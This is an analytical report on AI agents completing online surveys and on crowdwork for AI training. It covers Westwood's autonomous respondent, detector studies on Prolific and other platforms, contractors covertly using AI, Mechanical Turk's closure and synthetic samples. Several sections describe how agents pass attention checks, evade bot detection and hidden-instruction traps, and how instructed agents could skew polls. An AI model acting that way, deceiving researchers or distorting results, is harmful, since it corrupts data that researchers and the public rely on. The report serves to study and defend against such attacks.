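An autonomous respondent is a program that completes a whole survey by itself, whereas a person who pastes answers from a chatbot still has to open the survey and click through it. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested an autonomous respondent on 139 questions and concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response came from a human.

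### Westwood's experiment

Westwood ran most tests 300 times. Each time he gave the program a new identity, with its own age, gender, race, education, income, party and home state.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 attention checks from published research | Passed 99.8% |
| Questions about impossible experiences, such as visiting the moon | Never claimed one |
| Tasks few people can do, such as reciting the US Constitution | Declined 97.7% |
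| "If you are human type the number 17", or digits of pi if you are a language model | Typed 17 every time |

The program made only 10 mistakes on 6,000 attention checks, 20 in each of 300 runs, so at least 290 runs passed every check.

The program's answers were also consistent with one another. In one run it played an 88-year-old woman with three children, and it reported spending no time at children's sports events because her children had grown up. Average rent rose from $591 a month for the poorest identities to $2,154 for the richest. The program named 30.0% of state capitals correctly when playing people without a high school diploma and 95.5% when playing people with a postgraduate degree.

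Some results could have revealed that the respondent was a program. It named 74.8% of the capitals overall, which Westwood considered unrealistically high. On a questionnaire about wanting to see society fall into chaos, it never agreed with two of the statements under any identity. Westwood didn't give the same questions to a large group of people for comparison, so his results show that the answers were plausible but not that they matched a real population's.

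404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported that the program "evaded detection 99.8 percent of the time", but that figure covers only the attention checks. To save time, Westwood generated the 300 sets of answers without running the part that moves the mouse and types. He showed separately that the full program could fill in a survey on Qualtrics, a widely used survey website. He didn't measure how often software that tracks the mouse and keyboard would catch it.

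### How a few fake answers can change a result

Westwood also told the program to favour one party. It chose the Republican candidate for president in 2028 in 38.3% of runs without this instruction, 97.3% when told to favour Republicans, and 1.0% when told to favour Democrats. The party membership it reported barely changed, so a pollster who checked only the sample's party balance would have noticed nothing odd.

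He then looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which had 1,599 respondents on average. Adding between 10 and 52 fake answers would have changed which candidate was ahead. In a poll of 1,600 people, a lead of one percentage point is 16 people, so 17 extra answers for the other candidate reverse it. A close poll is equally vulnerable to 17 people who lie.

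An attacker also has to get fake respondents into the sample. If a pollster draws about 1,600 people at random from a panel of 200,000, the attacker needs about 2,100 fake accounts on the panel to expect 17 in the sample. Far fewer might be enough on a platform where members choose their own surveys, because a program could wait for one particular poll. Westwood thought polls that recruit people by random phone number or postal address were probably immune.

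The program could distort experimental results without being told to. One experiment tested whether people are less willing to support a military strike on a democracy than on a country that is not one. The program guessed the purpose in at least 84% of runs, and its answers tended to support the hypothesis. Its support for a strike differed by 34 percentage points between the two kinds of country, compared with about 9 points among people in an earlier study. If such programs made up 10% of a sample, a true difference of 9 points would appear as 11.5 points.

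Such programs, unlike the respondents with false locations in 2018, make an effect look larger, and researchers may be slower to question a result they hoped for. The distortion was much smaller, at 3 points, in Westwood's other experiment, which was about attitudes to welfare.

### The dispute over what he had shown

Westwood did not claim that programs like his already dominated survey panels, and he doubted that anyone could measure exactly how common they were. The debate that followed was mostly about whether anyone had found such programs in real data.

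In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (February 2026), Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues extended his warning to behavioural experiments, which often measure how quickly people respond. They had found unusual response-time patterns in one of their own Prolific datasets and suggested that bots might have produced them.

Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, reanalysed that dataset, compared it with data from a similar offline task, and found no basis for the suspicion. He also argued that building a bot for one task would cost more than it earned. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted that their evidence was insufficient, but they posted videos of bots completing three typical experiments. They had made these bots just by writing prompts, which weakens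 Chetverikov's point about cost, though the videos are evidence only of what bots can do.

Westwood and Samuel Frederick had meanwhile replied to the original letter in a piece whose title called AI contamination "real and substantial". They had audited one platform, using typing speed and pasting as signs of AI. Those signs can't distinguish a program from a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer.

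Rothschild and colleagues objected to exactly this kind of confusion. They sent their answer to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the other two letters, on 27 February. The journal rejected it on 22 May, and they posted it online unchanged. They argued that Westwood and others had run together three different situations:

- A person takes a survey and gets help from a chatbot with some of the answers.
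- A person gives a program the link to a survey, and the program completes it.
- A program operates inside a survey platform without human involvement, taking part repeatedly and escaping detection.

Westwood had demonstrated the second. The third is much harder, because the program needs a credible account history and must avoid patterns that link it to other fake accounts. Rothschild and colleagues wanted someone to test whether programs could do this on a large enough scale to affect results.

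They also complained that nobody could verify Westwood's main claims because he had withheld his code. The complaint is only partly fair, because Westwood released the code that generates the answers and withheld only the scripts that enter them into Qualtrics. Other researchers can therefore check the answers, but not how the complete program behaves on a survey page.

The second and third situations are also harder to tell apart than they seem. A platform member could pass the identity check in person and then have a program answer every survey. The account would have a real owner and a real history, like the accounts that people rent to strangers. Gordon pointed out in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* that good platforms allow one account per person and limit how many surveys each can take, which makes fraud less profitable. But those limits do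 less to deter someone who only wants to avoid doing the work.

Some surveys can be answered without an account. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one from September 2025 that researchers publicised through clinics and social media. They expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334. The researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses, but they had no proof, and older kinds of bot can also flood a survey. Platform security could not have helped them in either case.

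### Looking for agents on ten platforms

Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, led the largest attempt to count AI agents on survey platforms. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), he and his colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 groups from ten platforms. They used Prolific's bot check, which detects signs that a program is operating the browser, and six other behavioural signs.

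The check flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk and fewer than 1% of about 4,800 from the other 12 groups, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The study's own summary gives 11–16% for Mechanical Turk and no more than 1% for any other platform.

Gordon and colleagues thought most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots, which fill in forms without understanding them. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. When the researchers gave the same survey to three AI agents, the agents did better than people on nearly every measure. This is a good reason to think the check mostly caught something cruder than a modern AI agent. But any capable agent that escaped the check would have counted as a careful human respondent, so the poor quality of the flagged responses can't show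 how many capable agents the check missed.

The study also found that differences between groups of human respondents affected data quality several times more than agents or chatbot help did. Direct panels, which recruit their own members as Prolific does, did better than marketplaces, the worst of the three platform types compared. In Bradley (2026), *The AI agent debate in online research*, Prolific's chief executive put the cost of each respondent who met a 90% quality threshold at $8.26 on direct panels and $74.43 on marketplaces. He called the threat from agents "more hypothetical than empirical" on the platforms that researchers use.

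Prolific had a commercial interest in both findings. It funded the study and built the detector, two of the authors work for it, and a third used to advise it. The other authors were academics who told Retraction Watch that Prolific hadn't paid them. Westwood turned down an invitation to collaborate. He pointed to the company's financial stake and said nobody could verify the results, because Prolific had not made the detector available to outside researchers. Prolific's customers can turn on the detector in their own studies, but they can't see all of its rules or thresholds.

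Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of online surveys and had no part in the project, called it "rigorous". *A Crisis of Unverifiable Data* is more sceptical of platforms in general. It documents irregularities in data from Prolific and warns against trusting even the most reputable companies to guarantee sound data.

### How much the detector's perfect score proves

*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes how Prolific tested the detector. The company recruited 125 of its members with the highest approval ratings and had five AI agents complete the same survey 25 times each. Four used commercial products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity. Prolific's engineers built the fifth to avoid detection.

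| Method | Agents caught | People cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's bot check | 100% | 100% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 71% |
| Google's reCAPTCHA score, as used by Qualtrics | 96% | 93% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 96% |
| Questions few people can answer | 47% | 69% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 86% |
| Consistency between answers | 30% | 85% |

Mouse tracking detected agents because people averaged 85 movements per page, while most agents made 6 to 10. But where agents are rare, most of its flags would be wrong, and detectors of chatbot text have the same problem when such text is rare.

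The bot check made no mistakes on the 124 human surveys in Retraction Watch's account. That is encouraging, but a detector that wrongly flags 2.4% of people would still have a 5% chance of clearing 124 in a row:

(1 − 0.024)<sup>124</sup> ≈ 0.05

The test therefore can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 2.4%, or 24 people in a study of 1,000. To bring this limit down to 0.5%, Prolific would have needed to test about 600 people without a mistake. The people it chose may also have been unusually easy to recognise as human. Prolific warns that the check may wrongly flag people who use assistive technology.

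The comparison of ten platforms is some further evidence that false alarms are rare. Outside Mechanical Turk, the check flagged fewer than 1% of responses, so even if every flag was wrong, the false-alarm rate among those respondents was only about 1%.

Missed agents are a more serious uncertainty. Prolific tested only five agents, running each 25 times with the same prompt, and catching one agent 25 times is mostly evidence about that agent. If the 125 runs had been separate tests, they would also have limited the miss rate to about 2.4%. Even if the five agents were a random selection from all the kinds in use, the detector could miss 45% of those kinds and still have a 5% chance of catching all five, because 0.55<sup>5</sup> is about 0.05. They weren't a random selection, so the share it misses could be higher still.

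The estimate of how common agents are depends on what share of them the check catches. If it catches every agent, fewer than 1% of the responses outside Mechanical Turk came from agents. If it catches only a fifth of them, the true share could be nearly 5%.

The agent that Prolific built was supposed to be the hardest to detect, and the check caught it every time. But it was the only one of the five that often failed ordinary attention checks, which Westwood's program almost always passed. A more capable agent might have been a harder test of the check.

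### An independent audit

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first gave their survey to 211 people in person, so they could be certain that humans had completed it without relying on a company's detector. Of the 12 tests they tried, they kept five that fewer than 2% of these people but more than 40% of commercial agents failed. One measured typing, two used hidden instructions that only a program would read, one set a task beyond most people's knowledge, and one was reCAPTCHA.

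They then counted how many respondents on each platform failed at least one of the five tests.

| Source of respondents | Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
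| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) overstated these results when they wrote, in the commentary *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, that the results confirmed "significant penetration of AI bots" on all the major platforms. Only 12 participants on Prolific failed a test, and the difference between them and the people tested in person could be due to chance. On the other platforms, some of the participants who failed may have been humans who pasted text or looked up answers, which nobody tested in person could do unnoticed with a research assistant in the room.

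The same explanation may account for part of the gap between the two studies. On the typing test alone, 1.5% of Prolific respondents failed, close to Gordon and colleagues' figure. But 37% of Mechanical Turk respondents failed it, more than twice the share that Prolific's check had flagged. In both studies, Mechanical Turk did far worse than any other platform.

Zhang and colleagues also found that people who failed a test considered it more ethical to use AI to complete surveys. They took this as a sign that AI responses can shift a survey's results. But people who use AI to complete surveys would probably also call it ethical, so this difference doesn't show that programs answered without a person involved.

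To find out whether better agents could have escaped detection, the researchers asked independent experts to build some. The tests caught all six agents built by experts who hadn't seen the survey. Agents did better with a person's help. When someone assisted ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, a third of its runs passed every test, though a flaw in the survey's design may have contributed.

Another expert, who knew all the tests and could practise on the survey, built an agent that none of the first four tests ever caught. The expert did not try to get the agent past reCAPTCHA. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 minutes for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

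Zhang and colleagues concluded that such an agent was too slow and expensive to be worth using. Tchernichovski and Jacoby found this less reassuring, because the cost of running AI agents has been falling rapidly. The cost would have to fall by 84% for this agent to break even. Westwood had estimated a cost of about five cents for an ordinary survey, which suggests that most of this agent's $6.23 cost came from getting past the tests.

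Also, the cost deters only people who take surveys for the money. Someone trying to influence a poll doesn't need to make a profit. In any of Westwood's seven polls, 52 fake answers would have changed the leader. At $6.23 each, they would cost about $324, plus the cost of obtaining the accounts.

The contrast between the seven experts' agents also shows how much these tests, like gold questions, depend on secrecy. Zhang and colleagues advised researchers to keep changing their tests. Tchernichovski and Jacoby replied that this is difficult in science, which relies on shared methods, and that people running agents can learn what to avoid from every published set of tests.

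### Prolific's double refund

Secrecy makes it hard for customers to judge whether a detector works, so a seller may offer a guarantee to reassure them. Prolific advertises its double refund for "any AI agent our powerful study checks miss", but it pays only for submissions that its own bot check rates "low authenticity", the worst rating.

Prolific's guarantee covers studies published after 31 March 2026 that have the bot check switched on and use one of four approved survey tools. Prolific pays in credits for future studies, not cash. It doesn't accept a "mixed" rating, a researcher's own suspicions or the results of any other detector as evidence.

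Suppose a study costs $2 per submission and 20 of its 1,000 submissions come from agents. If the check catches 15 of them, the researcher gets $60 in credits but can't recover the $10 paid for the five it missed. If the check caught only five, Prolific would owe just $20, so the guarantee costs Prolific less when the check misses more agents.

Prolific has reasons for refusing other evidence. If researchers could choose the detector, they could choose one that flags many people. The visual illusions in Prolific's test wrongly flagged 29% of humans, so a researcher who relied on them could claim a double refund for about 290 people in a study of 1,000 with no agents. Honest participants could also lose their pay or accounts because of an unreliable test. Prolific also has some incentive to catch agents, since customers who found many by other means might leave.

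For these reasons, the researcher shouldn't decide who gets a refund, but the seller doesn't have to decide either. An outside laboratory could test the check on agents that Prolific had never seen and publish the error rates without revealing how the check works. Gordon has publicly invited Westwood to try his own program against the check. If the check caught that program too, it would have caught six kinds of agent instead of five, and by the same calculation as before, it could still be missing 39% of the kinds of agent that exist.

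## 2023–2026: AI training work and the closure of Mechanical Turk

Survey researchers pay people for their opinions, while AI developers pay them for material to train models. For years most of that material was simple labels. In *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, an essay in In These Times, the Mechanical Turk worker Krista Pawloski describes her first job on the platform in 2008, which was tagging photos with as many keywords as she could. A photo of a cloud might also be tagged "sky", "daylight" and "atmosphere". For another job, she said "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times in a day.

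Models can now do simple tasks such as labeling clouds, so developers increasingly pay for work that models still get wrong, which fewer people can do. Mechanical Turk tasks paid a few cents, whereas newer firms sell expert annotation and access to selected workers, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Mercor pays its contractors an average of about $133 a day. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) mentions pay above $50 an hour on some assignments.

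### What the experts write

Suppose a developer pays a doctor to improve a chatbot's medical answers. The doctor might write a prompt that the model tends to answer badly, such as a question from a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who wants to take ibuprofen. The doctor might then write an ideal answer for the model to imitate, and a list of grading criteria, often called a rubric:

| Feature of the reply | Points |
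|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding | 5 |
| Tells the patient to ask a doctor or pharmacist first | 3 |
| Mentions a safer painkiller | 2 |
| Tells the patient to stop taking warfarin | −6 |

A reply that warns about bleeding and recommends asking a pharmacist, but also tells the patient to stop taking warfarin, scores 5 + 3 − 6 = 2 out of 10. The developer can have another model apply the rubric to thousands of trial replies and train the chatbot to write replies that score well. A mistake in the rubric affects every reply scored with it, whereas a mislabelled photo is only one bad example.

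Gold questions are hard to make for this work. A prompt and its rubric cost $100 if they take two hours at $50 an hour, and paying a second doctor to do the same job produces another prompt, not a check on the first. Requesters can make gold questions when contractors only choose the better of two replies, but they have to use pairs on which experts agree. Those tend to be the easy pairs, which a chatbot would probably get right too. Gold questions can't cover the close cases, where the developer most needs a person's judgement, because those have no agreed answer.

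Covert AI use is a particular problem in AI training work. A contractor who asks ChatGPT which of two ChatGPT replies is better may submit a sensible rating, but OpenAI could have got that rating from ChatGPT without paying anyone. Repeated training on generated text can also make models worse, which researchers call model collapse. Developers sometimes train on generated text deliberately and can then select and check it, but they can't do that if they think a person wrote it.

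### The Bulba documents

A buyer with few gold questions depends more on hiring the right people. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarises a June 2025 report by *Inc.* magazine on internal Scale AI documents about Bulba Experts, a programme that trained Google's models. Scale was supposed to staff the programme with specialists. Instead, between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors flooded it with what the documents called spam: "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

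Gibberish is worthless but easy to recognise, whereas incorrect information can look fine to anyone who doesn't know the subject.

Former contractors told *Inc.* that many spammers got paid because it was almost impossible to catch them all. A former queue manager, who reviewed contractors' work on Scale's platform Remotasks, said nobody verified the degrees that some projects required. The manager also recalled that the team that assigned workers had once sent over 800 spammers, who spammed every task.

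Scale told staff in memos and guidelines to refuse or remove contractors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. It also advised supervisors to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a detector of chatbot text. Neither control tested expertise. Some spammers Scale had caught returned by using a VPN, which hides a user's location, and ZeroGPT doesn't catch false information typed by a person. Verifying degrees would have addressed the actual requirement, provided that graduates did the work themselves rather than renting out their accounts.

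A Scale spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the company had safeguards to remove spam before delivering work to customers. Scale could have paid spammers and still deleted their work, so this doesn't contradict everything the contractors said. But staff can remove only the spam they find, and the queue manager said there weren't enough people to track spammers down. How much spam reached Google is unknown.

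Casilli argues in *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* that Scale's hiring of highly educated workers was partly for show. Casilli cites a year-long investigation by the news organisation Africa Uncensored, which found that thousands of well-qualified "AI tutors" sat idle for months while people on minimal wages kept doing the work. If so, a buyer who had verified every tutor's degree still wouldn't have known who produced the data.

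### Contractors dismissed for using AI

In *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (September 2026), Cox revealed that contractors were reading ChatGPT users' real conversations to help OpenAI improve its models. The contractors rated and criticised ChatGPT's replies, checking, for instance, that the replies weren't too flattering. The following week, in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox reported that contractors had lost such jobs for using AI.

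Cox spoke to three contractors working on projects for OpenAI, some of which involve more than 10,000 people. Two of the three said that colleagues had lost their jobs over AI use, and one said it happened "all the time". One contractor admitted using AI for "a little boost" and shared what they said was their termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor, which said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. OpenAI declined to comment.

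Other contractors review the work and look for signs of AI, such as repetitive words, too many dashes and very fast completion. Under their guidelines, reviewers must judge "the overall pattern, not one clue" and can't use detectors such as GPTZero, which the guidelines describe as unreliable. Reviewers can't use AI themselves, even to translate a comment or correct its grammar. They also aren't allowed to tell contractors why they suspect AI use, because that would make it easier to hide.

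The ban on detectors is sensible, given how many honest people they can wrongly flag. But reviewers who look for dashes can make the same mistake, and neither OpenAI nor Mercor has published how often its reviewers are wrong. Contractors often post an example in a group chat and ask whether it is AI-generated, and one told Cox that the answer is usually yes. That is only the group's opinion, though, and people tend to post examples that already look suspicious.

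Looking for several clues helps, but it helps less when the clues are related. Suppose each of three clues appears in the work of 10% of honest contractors. If the clues are unrelated, one honest contractor in 1,000 will show all three, or 10 in a project with 10,000 honest contractors. But the clues may be related, since a professional writer may both work fast and like dashes. If half of the people who show the first clue also show the second, and half of those show the third, 250 honest contractors will show all three.

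Employers could measure how often each reviewer wrongly accuses an honest person of using AI. They could watch some people write answers, generate others with a chatbot, and mix both into the reviewer's queue. These would serve as gold questions about origin, which an employer can create even for tasks with no answer key for quality, such as replying to a patient. A fair test would also have to include chatbot answers that someone had edited, since contractors who use AI probably edit its answers too.

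A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox that they either chose replies at random or deliberately picked the worst. Even a perfect AI detector would not catch this, because it doesn't involve AI.

The contractor doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating replies too. Suppose 300 raters share the work equally, and honest ones pick the better of two replies 80% of the time. A saboteur who chooses at random half the time and picks the worse reply the other half is right 25% of the time. This lowers average accuracy across the whole job by less than 0.2 percentage points, but the damage is greater on the replies the saboteur rates. A majority of three honest raters is right 89.6% of the time, compared with 72% if one of the three is the saboteur. An employer that noticed the pattern could reverse the saboteur's choices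 and be right 75% of the time.

### Secret criteria and false accusations

There is a good case for keeping the clues secret, because gold questions stop working once workers recognise them, and a contractor who knows that reviewers look for dashes can delete them. But secrets are hard to keep when thousands of people work on a project. Business Insider found 85 documents about Scale's projects that anyone with the link could open, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Some spreadsheets labelled workers as "cheating". Other files named people as "mistakenly banned", so Scale evidently knew some of its bans were wrong.

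Keeping the evidence secret makes wrongful dismissals harder to find, because contractors can't explain evidence they don't know about. The risk to an honest contractor also adds up over time. If reviewers have a 0.5% chance of wrongly dismissing someone each week, the chance over 50 weeks is 1 − 0.995<sup>50</sup>, or about 22%.

Workers on Mechanical Turk had long complained about automatic suspensions. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, blames some of these suspensions on faulty algorithms. Kauffman, who worked on the platform before becoming an organiser with Turkopticon, also says that its security system could ban people for sharing an internet address, even if they were relatives living together. Such a rule makes it harder for one person to run several accounts, but a shared address doesn't show whether the accounts belong to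 one person or a family.

During one wave of suspensions over payment accounts, Turkopticon received about 150 reports within a few days and 305 within about two weeks, according to Computer Weekly. A few dozen workers began to get their accounts back in that time. Pawloski writes that Turkopticon has helped more than 1,000 workers fix erroneous suspensions over the past few years. That count doesn't give an error rate, because Amazon hasn't said how many accounts it suspended correctly.

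An employer can keep its list of clues secret and still offer an appeal. It could show the contractor the suspect answer, ask them to do a similar task on a video call, and have a new reviewer judge the result. If this takes an hour of two people's time at $50 an hour, it costs $100, while a contractor who works 20 hours a week at the same rate loses $1,000 for every week of a wrongful dismissal. Such an appeal would have made no sense for a single five-cent task on Mechanical Turk, but it might have for a suspension that cost someone their main income.

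The appeal would protect honest experts better than it caught dishonest ones. A doctor who used a chatbot to save time could still do well on the call, because it checks what the doctor knows, not who wrote the earlier answer.

### The end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk to new customers on 30 July 2026. It said in a notice on the service's website that existing users would not be affected. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, said in *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce* that it would keep investing in security and availability but planned no new features.

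News of the full closure followed on 25 August. According to Kauffman, Amazon showed the announcement to only a fraction of users, and most of the workers Kauffman encountered heard about it from each other. Amazon sent an email two days later. Pawloski told CNBC that some insurance and travel companies still relied on the platform and had about five weeks to find another.

The platform closed on 30 September. Requesters had until 30 October to review the last submissions, and Amazon would automatically approve any they had not reviewed, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Amazon's instructions covered refunds, bonuses and tax documents, but included no way for workers to transfer their approval records to another platform.

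Amazon said only that it had decided to close the service "following an assessment", and TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) confirms that it gave no specific reason. Other people have offered several:

| Explanation | Who offers it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon neglected the platform while rivals attracted its workers | Pawloski | Amazon had already said it planned no new features |
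| Amazon has another service for collecting training data | Wheatley | The other service used Mechanical Turk's workers |
| AI can now do the tasks | The Next Web | Models do many of them well, but demand for labelled data has grown |

Pawloski's explanation fits Amazon's statements best. The service Wheatley (2026) refers to in *Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support* is SageMaker Ground Truth, which helps customers organise labelling jobs. Mechanical Turk was one of the workforces customers could choose in Ground Truth, and it was removed as an option on the same day. Ground Truth could replace the website where requesters posted tasks, but not the people who did them.

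The Next Web bases its explanation on the finding that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI. That figure was the higher estimate from a small experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, who used a task that was unusually tempting to do with AI. AI may still have taken over much of the cheapest work while developers spent more on experts. Poor data may also have driven customers away, since Mechanical Turk did far worse than any other platform in both of the 2026 searches for AI agents. But there is no public evidence that either problem influenced Amazon's decision.

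Sama, another labelling company and a former contractor for Meta and OpenAI, blamed lawsuits when it told creditors that it was going into liquidation (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Its closure is no better as evidence that AI has replaced these workers.

### Researchers on whether crowdsourcing can survive

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, most of whom work on natural language processing. The survey ended in March 2026, before Amazon announced the closure of Mechanical Turk. One hundred of the researchers had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 of those had noticed answers that seemed to come from a language model.

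This 44% is the share of researchers who noticed a problem, and a single suspicious answer was enough to count. It doesn't measure how many workers caused problems. The figure was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, who may have run more studies or become better at noticing problems. The survey may also have attracted researchers who were already worried.

Of the 44 researchers, 41 had expected AI use and 31 had taken precautions, most commonly warnings (21 researchers) and attention checks (19). Ten expected AI use but did nothing to prevent it, and five of them didn't know what to do. The paper's abstract gives only the proportion for this last group: "half were unsure what precautions to take."

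Many of these researchers relied on the same clues as OpenAI's reviewers. Twenty-eight mentioned an AI-like writing style, 28 mentioned unusually fast work, and only five used automated detectors. Such clues can't prove that someone used AI, but 17 researchers rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers, and seven withheld payment. Six kept the suspect answers in their data without marking them.

Most respondents didn't want a complete ban on AI help. Of the 120 who described when it was acceptable, 14 said never. Another 61 would allow it for some purposes, such as correcting grammar or finding facts, and 40 would allow it in studies of AI use itself. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey, which had no instruction against it.

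Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that crowdsourcing can survive only if researchers stop treating it as a quick way to collect data. When a study depends on authentic human answers and other precautions aren't enough, they suggest using a laboratory or supervising people online. One respondent already preferred a small in-house group and random checks of its work. Supervision removes much of the saving that attracted researchers to crowdsourcing. Paying someone $30 an hour to watch 500 participants one at a time, for 20 minutes each, adds $5,000 to the cost of a study.

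Ten respondents would allow a different arrangement, in which a model writes the first draft and the worker checks it.

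## 2023–2026: Measuring what a person adds when models can do the task

A requester who has a model do the work first still has to decide which of its answers to show to a person. Suppose a model sorts posts into two equally common categories and is right 97% of the time, while people are right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. When a person disagrees with the model, the model is still right 78% of the time. The requester should therefore keep the model's label even when the person disagrees, so paying for the person's answer doesn't change any labels.

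But the model will be more reliable on some posts than on others. If it is right only 60% of the time on a certain kind of post and a person disagrees with its label, the chance that the label is correct falls to 14%, so the requester should change it. Human answers are most worth buying for the kinds of posts on which the model is unreliable.

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CrowdAgent*, tested a system that looks for those weak spots. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and several smaller models sorted posts about disasters into categories. The system sent people 5% of the posts at a time, choosing varied posts whose labels were the least certain.

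| Stage | Accuracy afterwards | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First labels from a language model | 76.9% | $0.56 |
| Two smaller models | 79.3% | $0.18 |
| People label 5% | 82.2% | $2.69 |
| Three more rounds of models | 83.6% | $2.01 |
| People label another 5% | 86.3% | $2.69 |
| Two more rounds of models | 86.4% | $1.58 |
| People label another 5% | 89.4% | $2.72 |

Before the first human batch, about 21% of the labels were wrong. Correcting a random 5% of the posts would therefore have raised accuracy by about one percentage point, whereas the chosen batch raised it by 2.9 points. The last two rounds of models cost about $10 per percentage point gained, and the human batch that followed cost less than $1 per point.

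Current models are far stronger than GPT-4o mini, so they would make fewer mistakes and leave less for people to correct. A system like this also can't find mistakes the models make confidently, because it never sends those posts to a person.

Researchers often justify replacing people with a model by showing that its labels match human ones. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) consider this weak evidence, because the human labels may themselves be poor measurements. They examined three papers that used models to rate the fluency of summaries in a well-known test set. The original human raters had compared five summaries at a time on a five-point scale. In the three papers, models rated summaries singly or in pairs. Some of the papers used other scales, and one gave the model no definition of fluency. Under these conditions, a model's ratings could correlate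 with the human ones without measuring the same thing.

Asking the model again doesn't show whether its label is correct either. Harvey and colleagues distinguish reliability, which is whether a measurement can be repeated, from validity, which is whether it is correct. If a model gives the same wrong label ten times, its labels are reliable in this sense but not valid.

### Simulated survey respondents

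People ought to be hardest to replace in opinion surveys, where the right answer is whatever the respondent thinks. Several companies nevertheless sell synthetic samples, which they make by having a language model answer as thousands of invented people, each with specified traits such as age, race and party.

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center published a test of whether synthetic samples can reproduce the results of high-quality polls. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) found that the samples estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Smith reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) that they also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

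Exaggerated differences between groups can cancel out in a national figure. Suppose two parties are equally large, and 60% of one party's supporters and 40% of the other's favour a policy. A model that usually gives simulated supporters their party's typical view might put the figures at 90% and 10%. The national figure would still be right at 50%, although both party figures would be wrong by 30 percentage points. A buyer who checked the sample only against national figures wouldn't notice these errors.

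In *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026), Pew rules out using AI to create or model public opinion. Its objection doesn't depend entirely on accuracy. Pew accepts that AI may get better at imitating people's answers, but considers asking real people a core principle of polling.

A digital twin is a more ambitious substitute, meant to predict the answers of one real person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes 19 studies in which each twin had access to its person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between twins and people was 0.20, so the twins' answers accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model without personal information. Newer models may do better, but someone would still have to ask each person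 hundreds of questions before building the twin.

The polling firm Verasight has also tested synthetic samples, though it has an interest in the result because it sells surveys of real people. Its *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports errors of up to 12.8 percentage points on questions that pollsters seldom ask. Buyers would most want synthetic answers to these questions, since good human data often already exists for the others.

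Election results can be used to check the accuracy of synthetic polling data. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 races. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 for same-day polling averages. With so few races, the difference could be due to chance. But where polling averages already exist, synthetic data would have to be clearly better to be worth buying.

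### How much ten models' answers are worth

Buying more simulated respondents barely reduces the error. When Verasight went from 500 to 5,000, the error fell from 6.8 points to 6.7. The same increase in randomly chosen people would cut the sampling error by about two-thirds. AI generated all the simulated respondents, so adding more mostly repeated the same errors.

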